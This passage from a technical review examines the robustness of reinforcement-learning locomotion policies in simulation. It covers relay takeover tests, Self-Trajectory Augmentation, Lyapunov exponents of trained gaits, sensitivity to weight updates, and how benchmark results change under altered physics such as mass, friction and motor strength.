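The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances between clusters. A wide gap on the page can correspond to a small difference in the robot, and two nearly identical gaits could form separate clusters if each one repeats precisely. Lan and colleagues also report the same separation on all the bodies, including Ant, where takeovers rarely fail, so separate clusters can't be enough to cause a fall. The outcome depends on whether the new policy can bring the body from the previous policy's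 states to its own.

The robot's speed at takeover may matter as much as its posture. Lan and colleagues trained 40 more SAC humanoids with random settings, such as learning rate and network size, and used the best ten as sources. The original SAC policies failed on 16.6% of the states from these new sources, compared with 38.0% before. They suggest a likely reason is that some of the new sources were slower, and a slow robot is easier to take over.

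Other results from the study fit this explanation. Excluding the survival bonus of 2,500 over 500 steps, the SA-PPO sources earned roughly three times as much reward as the SAC sources, mostly from speed. SAC failed on 83.8% of the SA-PPO states. On Walker2d, the sources also earned more from the states where SAC went on to fail than from those where it succeeded. Posture could still explain the failures, since fast and slow policies may also hold the body differently. An experiment that matched the sources for speed could separate the two explanations.

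Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, cite the posture finding as one case of a more general effect they call policy confounding. A policy that always behaves the same way creates patterns among its observations that hold only while it stays on its usual path, and a learning algorithm can come to rely on them.

Suau and colleagues' main example is a T-shaped maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct, and the policy has to remember it. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. Once the policy has learned a separate shortest path for each colour, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its position in the maze already indicates the colour. Suau and colleagues trained PPO in this maze and then put ice in the middle, which made the policy slip from one path to the other. Its return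 dropped because it then followed the new path to the wrong goal.

The mathematical version compares the variables needed to predict rewards and next states everywhere with those needed to predict them in the states that a given policy π visits. Suau and colleagues prove that the second set is never larger than the first and is sometimes smaller. In the extreme case, a policy that stands still can ignore every variable.

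This could happen in many ways in a running robot. If the torso always leans by the same amount when the left knee is bent, the policy can rely on the knee angle and give little weight to the lean. Another policy may leave the robot with the same knee angle but a different lean, and an action based on the knee angle will then be wrong. This would explain why a policy can fall from a state that looks safe. But it is a hypothesis about the humanoids, because Lan and colleagues didn't test which inputs their policies relied on.

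### Value estimates before a fall

Like TD3, SAC learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each action. Lan and colleagues compared this estimate at the moment of takeover with what happened next. The table gives averages for SAC policies that took over from other SAC policies.

| Task | Own states | Takeovers that succeeded | Takeovers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
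| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

On all three bodies, the estimate is lower on average before a failure than before a success, but it doesn't predict failure reliably. For Humanoid, the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 182 for successes and 136 for failures. No single threshold would work across sources, since the average is 145 before failures on TD3 states and 140 before successes on SA-PPO states. The estimates before successes are also far too low, given that these humanoids went on to earn nearly as much as the source policies.

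Low estimates seem to indicate unfamiliar states at least as much as dangerous ones, so they are more useful for choosing what to practise than for predicting a fall.

### Training from other policies' states

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on takeovers. Lan and colleagues first trained several extra SAC policies and collected states from the best 75% of their runs. They then trained a new SAC policy, starting about 90% of its episodes from these states and the rest from the standard start. They ended each episode that began from a collected state once the policy had lasted a set number of steps, usually 100.

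The table shows how often the new policies failed on states from SAC policies that had played no part in their training.

| Extra policies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 | 55.7 | 41.5 | 24.0 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Walker2d | 26.9 | 28.6 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Hopper | 32.6 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

(For sixteen policies on Walker2d and Hopper, these figures match runs with a limit of 50 steps. With 100 steps, the rates were 5.4% and 2.6%.)

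With one extra policy, the failure rate on Humanoid rose from 38.0% to 55.7%. Lan and colleagues suspect that the new policy overfitted to this one source, from which it started nine out of ten episodes, but the results vary so much between policies that chance may have contributed. With eight sources the rate fell to 11.4%, and with sixteen it was no better. They attribute this to a humanoid having too many ways of running for sixteen policies to cover.

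All the extra sources were SAC policies, but the failure rate also fell on states from other algorithms. With eight sources, it fell from 48.8% to 24.8% on PPO states and from 83.8% to 59.9% on SA-PPO states. The benefit was considerably smaller than on SAC states.

The failure rate also depends on the length of the restarted episodes. With sixteen sources on Humanoid, it was 30.4% with a limit of 50 steps, 13.2% with 100, and 14.8% with 500. A limit of 50 steps probably cuts off many episodes before the robot falls. With 500, most of the training time goes to ordinary running after the difficult part is over.

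The main drawback is cost. Each extra policy needs its own three million steps, so sixteen of them multiply the total training by seventeen.

### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

A policy's gait changes during training, so its own past already contains unfamiliar states. Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA) stores these old states in an archive and restarts episodes from them. Lan and colleagues added it to SAC, and each round of training works as follows:

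1. With a probability of about 10%, the episode begins from the standard start and runs for up to 1,000 steps.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm draws five random candidates from the archive, picks the one with the lowest Q(s, π(s)), and runs the policy from there for up to 100 steps.
3. All the new experience goes into SAC's usual memory, the replay buffer.
4. The algorithm gives each new state a score, the sum of the next 50 rewards. A state enters the archive if its score is among the top 75% of recent ones.
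5. SAC updates the policy and Q as usual.

The score tests whether a state is controllable, and it takes little computation. The return of the whole run would be a poor substitute, because exploration noise can make the robot fall long after it has passed through a controllable state. When Lan and colleagues used the average reward over the rest of the run instead, the failure rate on SA-PPO states rose from 25.2% to 44.3%.

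As the policy improves, some old states no longer seem good enough. The algorithm therefore stores the highest entry threshold so far and only accepts candidate states that score at least that threshold divided by a constant. With a threshold of 200 and a constant of 1.6, a state needs a score of at least 125. Lan and colleagues used a constant of 1 for Humanoid and 1.6 for Walker2d and Hopper.

The table compares the failure rates of the tested policies after three million training steps each. The middle column does not account for the training of the sixteen extra policies.

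| Task and source of the states | SAC | Sixteen extra policies | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO | 83.8 | 58.1 | 25.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 26.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Hopper, SAC | 32.6 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

STA did not reduce the ordinary return on any of the three bodies. The return rose from 5,650 to 5,899 on Humanoid and barely changed on Walker2d and Hopper. Hopper also fell less often from the standard start, in 0.4% of runs instead of 5.8%.

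Choosing the candidate with the lowest value estimate accounts for much of the gain on Humanoid. The failure rate on SAC states was 19.7% with one random candidate, 8.5% with two, and 5.8% with five. More candidates made no consistent difference on Hopper, where value estimates for familiar and unfamiliar states are nearly equal.

Another test shows that the policy has to act from the old states again. SAC's replay buffer normally keeps the latest million steps. When Lan and colleagues made it large enough to keep all three million, the failure rate on Humanoid fell only to 34.1%, and on Walker2d it rose to 41.3%. Old data records what an earlier policy did in those states, so a restart is needed to see what the present policy does there, including its mistakes.

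The STA humanoids still run in one posture. When they start in another policy's posture, they shift into their own and keep running, so STA seems to have enlarged the basin of attraction around a single gait. The archive left many parts of the t-SNE map uncovered, which suggests that the policies learned something general about recovering balance rather than just practising every test pose.

The reported failure rates are probably somewhat too low, because Lan and colleagues compared settings for the constant on the same kind of takeover test that they used for the final results. On Hopper, the failure rate on SAC states was 14.1% with a constant of 1, about 23% with 1.1 and 1.3, and 9.8% with 1.6. This irregular pattern suggests that chance affects which constant does best. The advantage on Humanoid is much more reliable, because every setting they tried gave a failure rate below 10% on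 SAC states.

### What later work has added

No one seems to have published a repeat of the relay test on these robots with newer algorithms, so the failure rates come from a single set of 160 policies from 2023. Repeating the test requires little more than a few independently trained policies and a simulator that can restore a saved state.

Lan and colleagues left open how to find controllable states that no trained policy visits, and how to certify that a policy won't fail in any of them. Even a perfect score in the relay test would cover only states the source policies visited. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) addresses the related problem of judging a policy on tasks it hasn't seen. It defines certificates, which are conditions that a correctly generalizing policy should satisfy, and reports that policies with fewer violations generalize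 better. That correlation can help rank policies, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular humanoid will stay up after a takeover.

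## How fast tiny differences in state grow

The relay test puts a policy into states far from its own gait, but a much smaller change can also make a robot move very differently. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) turned a simulated walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start of a run. After about 50 steps, the walker's motion was clearly different from its motion in the unchanged run, although the policy and the physics were both deterministic.

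### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two runs of the same policy start a tiny distance d₀ apart, and let d_t be the distance between their states after t steps. On average, the distance changes by a roughly constant factor per step, so

d_t ≈ d₀e^{λt}.

The rate λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, defined as the limit of (1/t) ln(d_t/d₀) as the starting gap d₀ approaches zero and the time t approaches infinity. It is called "maximal" because a gap can grow in some directions and shrink in others, and λ is the rate of the fastest growth.

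In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, λ is ln 1.2 = 0.18 without control and ln 0.9 = −0.11 under the gentle policy u = −0.3x.

At λ = 0.05, each step multiplies the gap between two states by 1.051. If growth stays exponential, a gap of 0.0001 takes ln(10,000)/0.05 = 184 steps to grow 10,000-fold to 1. Growth can't stay exponential for long, because joint angles and speeds have limits.

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small gap between states takes to grow about 2.7-fold, which is 20 steps when λ = 0.05. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless, but a prediction with a small enough starting error stays useful for much longer.

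In a chaotic system, nearby runs separate but stay within a bounded region. A positive exponent means only that they separate. The uncontrolled x, for example, has a positive exponent but grows without bound. To distinguish chaos from unbounded growth, Young and Pugeault computed one exponent for each dimension of the state and added them up. The sum is the growth rate of the volume of a small cloud of states. They call a system chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative.

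### Exponents of trained policies

Young and Pugeault trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of tasks simulated in MuJoCo. In three tasks, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and in a fourth a cheetah has to run. The other three tasks are simpler and involve steering a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

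For each policy, the experiment started with a separate displacement of 0.0001 along each dimension of the state and tracked all of them for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, the displacements were made perpendicular again and shrunk back to their original size, which kept them small enough to go on growing exponentially. The measurement was repeated from 20 starting states, for three random seeds per algorithm.

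All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the walker and cheetah tasks. On the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 was slightly chaotic. A controller that took no actions had an exponent of zero on every task, so Young and Pugeault conclude that the learned policies affect stability directly. This comparison is weak for the walker, because a passive walker collapses, and a body on the floor moves so little that small differences have little chance to grow.

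When the size of a single starting displacement was varied for one SAC policy on the walking task, the return jumped up and down between neighbouring sizes, and some runs earned far less than the policy's average. This test covered only one policy, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

To reduce the exponent, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 trains. This algorithm learns a model of the simulator and improves its policy on futures that the model predicts. The predictions include some randomness, so repeated predictions from one state differ. Young and Pugeault made three from each state and added their variance to the loss that training minimizes. The regularized policies gave these averages:

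| Task | Return | Return, regularized | Exponent | Exponent, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Pole, balance | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Pole, swing up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

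The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but stayed positive on all the walker and cheetah tasks. The walker's exponent fell sharply for standing, but by only 13% for walking and 18% for running.

Young and Pugeault also tested six of the tasks with random noise added to every observation. Under this noise, the regularizer improved returns on both pole tasks and on the walker's walking and running tasks, and made little difference on the other two. These gains don't match the changes in the exponent. Returns didn't improve on the standing task, where the exponent fell the most, but they did improve on the pole swing-up task, where it rose. The regularizer may therefore protect against noise for a reason other than reduced chaos.

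### Drifting apart without falling

Two robots can be in very different states while both run well. Suppose a hip swings between −20° and 20° once per stride. If one robot is half a stride ahead of the other, their hip angles differ by up to 40°, even though their gaits are identical.

On a limit cycle, an offset in timing neither grows nor shrinks, because the policy has no clock to correct it against. A robot that stumbles and loses a tenth of a stride stays a tenth of a stride behind after its gait has recovered. *Stable Synchronous Propagation in Feedforward Networks for Biped Locomotion* (2025) computes this effect for a model of the nerve circuits that produce the rhythms of two-legged locomotion. In the model's running gait, an offset in timing keeps its full size from one cycle to the next, while any other small deviation shrinks to 15% of its size or less.

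A perfectly steady run therefore has a maximal Lyapunov exponent of about zero, not a negative value. The walker's horizontal position, which Young and Pugeault included in the state, also keeps the exponent near zero, because a robot that starts a centimetre ahead stays a centimetre ahead.

A constant offset can't explain an exponent of 0.16, so something in the motion must amplify small differences. For example, the length of each stride may be sensitive to small changes in the previous one. Two runs then gradually get out of step, and the gap between them grows until it is as large as the gait allows, even if neither robot falls.

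In the regularizer table, for example, the standing walker without regularization has the highest exponent, 0.169. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 55 steps. Yet the walker's return is 973 out of 1,000, so the separation barely lowered it.

Comparing runs once per stride, such as whenever the left foot lands, removes most of the effect of timing. A return map takes the robot's state at one landing to its state at the next, and a gait corresponds to a state that the map leaves unchanged. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) gives the standard criterion for stability: near that state, every eigenvalue of the map must have magnitude less than 1, so that small deviations shrink from stride to stride. *HALO* (2026) learns compressed versions of such maps for a hopper and a humanoid controlled by policies trained with reinforcement learning.

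### Changing the weights instead of the state

A small change to a policy's weights alters the action at every step, whereas a displaced state disturbs the system only once, at the start. With b = 1 in the one-dimensional system, the policy u = −0.201x multiplies x by 0.999 per step, so a displaced x slowly returns to zero. If the weight changes by 1%, to −0.199, x grows by 0.1% per step instead of returning to zero.

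Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single training update changes the return on hopper, walker, cheetah and ant tasks in the simulator Brax. For each task they took 600 policies from various stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. They applied 1,000 alternative updates to each policy, differing only in the batch of experience used to compute them, and ran every updated policy once from the same start without noise.

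Policies with similar average returns had very different chances of a collapse, which Rahn and colleagues defined as a return after an update that was less than half the policy's most common post-update return. Some policies almost never collapsed, while others collapsed after up to roughly 10% of updates. In one pair of SAC hoppers with similar returns, the fragile policy ran with a curved, sometimes faster gait and the reliable one stayed upright.

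Rahn and colleagues found that the collapses were sudden. They paired successful and failing runs from updates of the same TD3 policy, and nearly all pairs earned reward at the same rate until one robot made a misstep. The misstep ended the walker's episode, while the cheetah got stuck in a low-reward state, from which it sometimes recovered. The two robots' states could still have diverged long before the misstep, because different states can earn the same reward.

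You can't always see the risk in a policy's ordinary behaviour. When Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate existing walker policies, the copies' average returns after an update correlated strongly with the originals' (0.97), but their probabilities of collapse correlated weakly (0.22). On the cheetah, both correlated strongly. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) also reports that, among policies trained by imitation, good and bad ones were very close together in weight space, although the imitation error varied smoothly between them.

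Rahn and colleagues made policies less fragile by screening updates. Before accepting an update, their method tries many possible next updates and compares the worst returns with those from before. It rejects the update if the worst returns have dropped too far. Forty training steps with this rule reduced the probability of collapse more than forty ordinary steps did, but the rule required many extra runs.

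Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a remedy that needs less computation. They had PPO predict the whole distribution of future returns and penalized states where that distribution had heavy tails. The standard deviation of the return after one update fell from 799 to 196 on the walker and from 234 to 58 on the hopper, but rose from 265 to 413 on the cheetah. These figures measure sensitivity to further training, so a policy whose return varies little after an update may still fall when started in an unfamiliar state.

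### Why the return can change so abruptly

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, connected the exponent to the smoothness of the return. Suppose a change of size δ, either to the starting state or to the weights, produces a gap of about δe^{λt} after t steps. The rewards at that step then differ by at most a constant times the gap, and discounting multiplies the difference by γ^t. This leaves two cases:

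- If λ is below −ln γ, discounting shrinks the differences faster than the gap grows. The return then changes at most in proportion to δ.
- If λ is above −ln γ, the differences grow until the gap reaches full size after about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on they can add up to roughly γ^T/(1 − γ), which is proportional to δ^α with α = −ln γ/λ.

With γ = 0.99, the border lies at λ = 0.01. For λ = 0.05, α is about 0.2, so making a change ten times smaller reduces its possible effect on the return by only 37%. A graph of the return can then be a fractal, with sharp jumps at every magnification and no well-defined slope for a gradient method to follow. With γ = 0.9, the border is at λ = 0.105, so the same motion gives a smooth return.

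The result is an upper limit on how rough the return can be. For example, if every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however chaotic the motion is. The theory also assumes that the run never ends. Wang and colleagues point out that the return is smooth if the run has a fixed length and the dynamics are differentiable. But at λ = 0.05, its slope after 1,000 steps could be of the order of e^50, or 5 × 10²¹, and a function that steep is smooth only in a formal sense. The termination condition adds discontinuities, as *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes for a humanoid.

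Wang and colleagues tested the theory on Hopper, among other tasks. Over a short interval of network weights, the return was nearly a straight line at γ = 0.8 and very jagged at γ = 0.99. But they drew the weights at random and used a reward based on height, so the test doesn't show how rough the return is around a trained running gait.

### Whether chaotic motion causes falls

A plausible mechanism is that chaos amplifies a tiny difference until the robot reaches the edge of its basin of attraction and falls. Testing this would take two steps. The first is to restart one policy many times with tiny displacements and compare the runs stride by stride. In the runs that fall, deviations should grow from one landing to the next before the fall, and a shift in timing should not account for all of that growth. The second is to lower the exponent while keeping speed, posture and return about the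 same. Fewer runs should then fall from the same starts. No study seems to have done both.

The closest is a fine-tuning method from Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*. They first trained policies normally, ran each from 128 starts, and kept the run with the highest return as a reference. Training then continued with a new reward. At each step, the method finds the observation in the reference run nearest to the robot's present one, and takes the observation that followed it as the target. If the robot's next observation is a distance D from the target, the reward is

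1 / (1 + 17D²/3).

The reward is 1 for a perfect match and 0.15 at a distance of 1. It covers every observed dimension, while the original reward for the walking humanoid constrains only its torso height, torso angle and speed. The new reward doesn't penalize a shift in timing, because the robot can join the reference run at any point. The table gives returns and exponents before and after fine-tuning.

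| Task | SAC return | SAC exponent | PPO return | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 976 → 974 | 0.066 → 0.005 | 961 → 904 | 0.046 → 0.053 |
| Walker, run | 759 → 735 | 0.084 → 0.011 | 656 → 635 | 0.107 → 0.064 |
| Humanoid, stand | 937 → 962 | 0.065 → 0.006 | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walk | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 | 28 → 4 | 0.012 → 0.005 |
| Humanoid, run | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 | 12 → 8 | 0.010 → 0.006 |

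For SAC, the exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56. Young and Pugeault also report a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, but in their own figures the exponent fell by a factor of at most about three, and it rose for the walker on the walking task.

Removing most of the chaos didn't raise the return on the SAC walkers, as it should have if chaos often made these robots fall. On the SAC humanoids the return rose by 9% on average, which Young and Pugeault attribute to fewer falls. Most of that average comes from the running task, where the confidence interval after fine-tuning is ±94, wider than the gain. Their direct evidence is one pair of walking runs from the same start, in which the original humanoid fell and the fine-tuned one stayed up. Fine-tuning also trained the policy for longer and pulled it towards its best recorded run, and either could prevent a fall even if lowering the exponent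 had no effect.

The PPO humanoids have low exponents but almost no return. They probably never learned to stand, and a robot on the ground can be very stable. The exponent is therefore a useful measure only for robots that are running.

Even then, the exponent describes only recovery from infinitely small changes. The one-dimensional policy that does nothing beyond x = 0.1 has an exponent of minus infinity because it cancels any small displacement in a single step, yet it fails from x = 0.2. The gentle policy has a higher exponent but recovers from much larger displacements. Young and Pugeault acknowledge a similar limit for their method, in which a robot that starts far from the states used to make the reference run may not converge to that run.

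## Changing the robot's strength, density and friction

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019) presents a benchmark for altered dynamics, such as a heavier torso or weaker motors. The benchmark covers two of the running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, in versions from OpenAI's Roboschool, a set of simulated tasks modelled on the MuJoCo ones.

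### Fixed, random and extreme physics

Three properties of each robot can vary. Power multiplies the force of the joint motors, density sets how heavy the torso is, and friction is the sliding friction of the joints. Each task comes in three versions. The fixed version uses the default values. The random version uses dynamics randomization, drawing new values for every episode from a range around the defaults.

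| Property | Hopper, fixed | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, fixed | HalfCheetah, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 1,000 | 750–1,250 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

The extreme version draws each property from two intervals, one below the random range and one above it, so all three properties lie outside their random ranges at once. A hopper may get weak motors and a heavy torso in one episode, and strong motors and a light torso in the next. Because the properties change together, readers can't tell from the success rates which one causes the most failures.

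Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a PPO policy trained on fixed physics would struggle at the corners of the random range and fail completely at the most extreme corners. The size of the performance drop therefore depends partly on how they chose the ranges.

In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + bu, the range of motor strengths b used in a test can change which policy scores higher. The gentle policy (k = 0.3) works if b is between 0.67 and 7.3, and the firm policy (k = 1.2) works if b is between 0.17 and 1.83. If a test draws b uniformly from 0.75 to 1.25, both always succeed. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5, the firm policy still always succeeds, but the gentle one succeeds 83% of the time. If the range is 0.1 to 3, the gentle policy succeeds 80% of the time and the firm one 57%.

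### Interpolation and extrapolation scores

Packer and colleagues trained policies on each of the three versions and tested them on all three, giving nine combinations. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and was then tested for 1,000 without further learning. The researchers searched over settings such as the learning rate, kept the settings that succeeded most often on the training version, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

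A run counts as a success if the robot walks 20 metres within 1,000 steps. Unlike the return, this measure gives no credit for standing still. But slow robots and fallen ones both count as failures, so a low success rate doesn't show whether a hopper with weak motors fell over or ran too slowly.

The benchmark has three scores:

- The default score is the success rate after training and testing on fixed physics.
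- The interpolation score is the success rate after training and testing on random physics. The test bodies are new but come from the training range.
- The extrapolation score combines three success rates on physics outside the training range: fixed training with a random test (DR), fixed training with an extreme test (DE), and random training with an extreme test (RE).

The combination is a geometric mean,

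extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3),

which is zero if any of the three rates is zero. It also hides large differences between them. A score of 10.4% could come from three rates of 10.4%, or from rates of 60%, 20% and 0.9%. The supplement gives the combined score for each robot but not the three separate rates.

The separate rates would have helped in judging dynamics randomization. The most direct measure of its benefit is how much better policies trained on random physics do than policies trained on fixed physics when both are tested on random physics. Calculating that requires the rate for the fixed-physics policies on that test (DR) on its own. Packer and colleagues report that policies trained on fixed physics usually did significantly worse on random physics, and worse still on extreme physics, but how much of that loss randomization recovered is unknown.

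### Success rates of the two robots

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, for policies that use an ordinary neural network. A2C is a simpler algorithm related to PPO. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes with the lowest returns.

| Robot | Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| Hopper | A2C | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
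| Hopper | EPOpt with PPO | 58.6 | 80.8 | 21.4 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A2C | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah | EPOpt with PPO | 99.8 | 99.3 | 53.4 |

With PPO, HalfCheetah succeeds almost as often across the whole random range as with a single body, while Hopper's success rate falls by more than half. The interpolation test draws its bodies from the same range as training, so unfamiliar physics doesn't explain the fall. Either PPO didn't learn to control so many different hoppers in 15,000 episodes, or some of those hoppers can't travel 20 metres under any policy.

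On the same test, EPOpt with PPO succeeds in 80.8% of episodes, so the great majority of the random hoppers can travel 20 metres. Most of PPO's failures must therefore come from what the policy learned rather than from the hoppers' physical limits.

However, the results vary widely between runs. EPOpt's default score on Hopper has a standard deviation of 47.5 points, about what five runs would give if three were nearly perfect and two failed completely. Its lead over PPO in interpolation is probably too large to be chance. Its leads in extrapolation, 11 points on Hopper and 15 on HalfCheetah, are less certain because there were only five runs.

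Training on varied physics also changed how the cheetah ran. In videos from one of the runs, cheetahs trained on fixed physics kept their bodies fairly level, while those trained on random or extreme physics leaned forwards. The forward-leaning cheetahs could recover after landing on their faces and kept their balance after violent leaps. The cheetahs' strides tended to become shorter and stiffer as the physics became more extreme, which slowed them down. Packer and colleagues suggest that the robot loses some speed but becomes more robust, because a short stride is harder to disrupt.

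### What the headline averages hide

The benchmark's main results are averages over six tasks, two with the robots and four classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm, and holding a pendulum upright. Averaging the extrapolation scores separately for the robots and the classic problems gives very different results from the combined average.

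| Algorithm | All six tasks | Four classic tasks | Two robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 63.7 | 85.0 | 21.1 |
| PPO | 48.4 | 60.3 | 24.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 59.3 | 70.2 | 37.4 |

A2C has the best overall extrapolation score only because it does well on the classic tasks. It comes last on the robots. PPO's average on the classic tasks is low mainly because it scored zero on the pendulum, even with fixed physics.

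Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalize well, and that only EPOpt combined with PPO outperforms them. The first conclusion is reasonable for the classic tasks but too favourable for the running robots, where neither ordinary algorithm averages more than 25% in extrapolation. The second is better supported, since EPOpt with PPO has the highest interpolation and extrapolation scores on both robots. But EPOpt's advantage depends on combining it with PPO, because EPOpt with A2C never succeeded on either robot.

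They also tested RL², which gives the policy a memory by using a recurrent network that reads past states, actions and rewards over two consecutive episodes with the same body. The policy could in principle learn in the first episode how strong or heavy the robot is and adjust its actions in the second. With A2C, its success rate on HalfCheetah was 88.0% in the default test, 62.5% in interpolation and 40.8% in extrapolation. On Hopper it almost never succeeded.

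That failure is weak evidence against adapting to the body, because PPO with a recurrent network but without RL² also scored zero on Hopper. The recurrent network itself was probably hard to train with so few episodes. The benchmark's ranges may also be too narrow for adaptation to matter much. In the one-dimensional system, a single k works for every motor as long as the strongest is less than eleven times as strong as the weakest. In the random versions of the two robots, each property's largest value is at most 2.2 times its smallest.

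Extreme physics doesn't always make a task harder. In the hill-climbing task, PPO scored 84.1% in interpolation and 90.2% in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues attributed the higher extrapolation score to the many extreme settings that combine a strong push with a light car. A similar mix of easy and hard bodies could affect the robots' extrapolation scores, which pool results from strong, light hoppers and weak, heavy ones.

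### Varied training on three robots

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared policies trained on default physics with policies trained on varied physics, testing both under the same conditions. This was a comparison missing from the benchmark by Packer and colleagues. They used the MuJoCo versions of Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and varied body mass, friction and gravity. For Walker2d and Hopper, they also varied a constant horizontal force that acts like wind. For each setting they trained 12 policies and tested each one in 20 episodes.

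The robot's strength, density and friction were drawn from a normal distribution around their default values, with a spread σ, and kept constant during each episode. The table gives the returns of Walker2d policies trained with PPO, either on the default physics or with σ = 0.2.

| Spread in the test | Trained on default physics | Trained on varied physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
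| 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Policies trained on default physics lose 13% of their return at σ = 0.2 and 34% at σ = 0.4. Training on varied physics didn't help. Even at σ = 0.2, where training and test match exactly, the return is 8% lower than for policies trained on default physics, although returns vary so much between policies that this difference may be chance.

Training with random noise on the motor commands did help. In tests at σ = 0.4, policies trained without such noise scored 920, and those trained with σ = 0.2 scored 1,952. This may be because the policy observes the effect of noise immediately and can correct it in the next step, whereas a change in mass requires different actions throughout the run.

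Other robots benefited more from varied physics. Zhao and colleagues compared training methods by plotting return against σ and measuring the area under the curve. The table gives this area for tests with altered physics. All the policies were trained with PPO.

| Change to training | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,114 | 1,640 | 1,871 |
| Varied physics | 2,233 | 1,940 | 3,748 |
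| Sensor noise | 2,314 | 1,168 | 3,589 |
| Bonus for random actions | 3,272 | 1,780 | 2,678 |
| Smaller network | 2,316 | 1,970 | 3,035 |
| Smaller network plus a linear part | 3,040 | 2,111 | 2,730 |

Training on varied physics doubled HalfCheetah's score, raised Hopper's by 18% and barely changed Walker2d's. The doubling is hard to interpret, because the score also rises if a policy runs faster on every version of the robot. PPO may have learned a gait that is faster as well as more robust.

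Simpler changes often helped as much. A network with 16 units per layer instead of 64 beat the standard one on all three robots. Adding a linear policy to the small network's output gave the highest score on Hopper. Adding it to the larger network's output lowered the Hopper score to 1,277, so network size seems to have mattered more than the linear policy. That fits the 2017 experiment, where linear policies were no more robust than RBF ones.

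When Zhao and colleagues trained Walker2d with PPO, training return and robustness both rose at first, but robustness later fell while return stayed high. Across seven variants of PPO, they found that training return correlated negatively with robustness on all three robots. They conclude that choosing an algorithm by its training return will often select the least robust one.

The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for noise than for altered physics. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.75 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. HalfCheetah's correlation is −0.95 for sensor noise and −0.84 for noise on the motor commands. For altered physics, the three robots' correlations are between −0.42 and −0.48. Training return is also a poor guide to robustness under altered physics, but these figures don't show that a higher return makes a policy worse.

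### Hurdles instead of varied physics

The sensor-noise results suggest that training with one kind of disturbance can sometimes prepare a policy for another. On HalfCheetah, training with noisy sensors prepared the policy for altered physics almost as well as training on varied physics did, but on Hopper the same noise lowered the score.

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) had already tried something similar with terrain in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. They trained a two-dimensional walker and a four-legged robot with a version of PPO that runs on many computers at once. They trained some policies on flat ground and others on courses with hurdles of varying height, with a new course generated for every episode. All received height measurements of the ground ahead.

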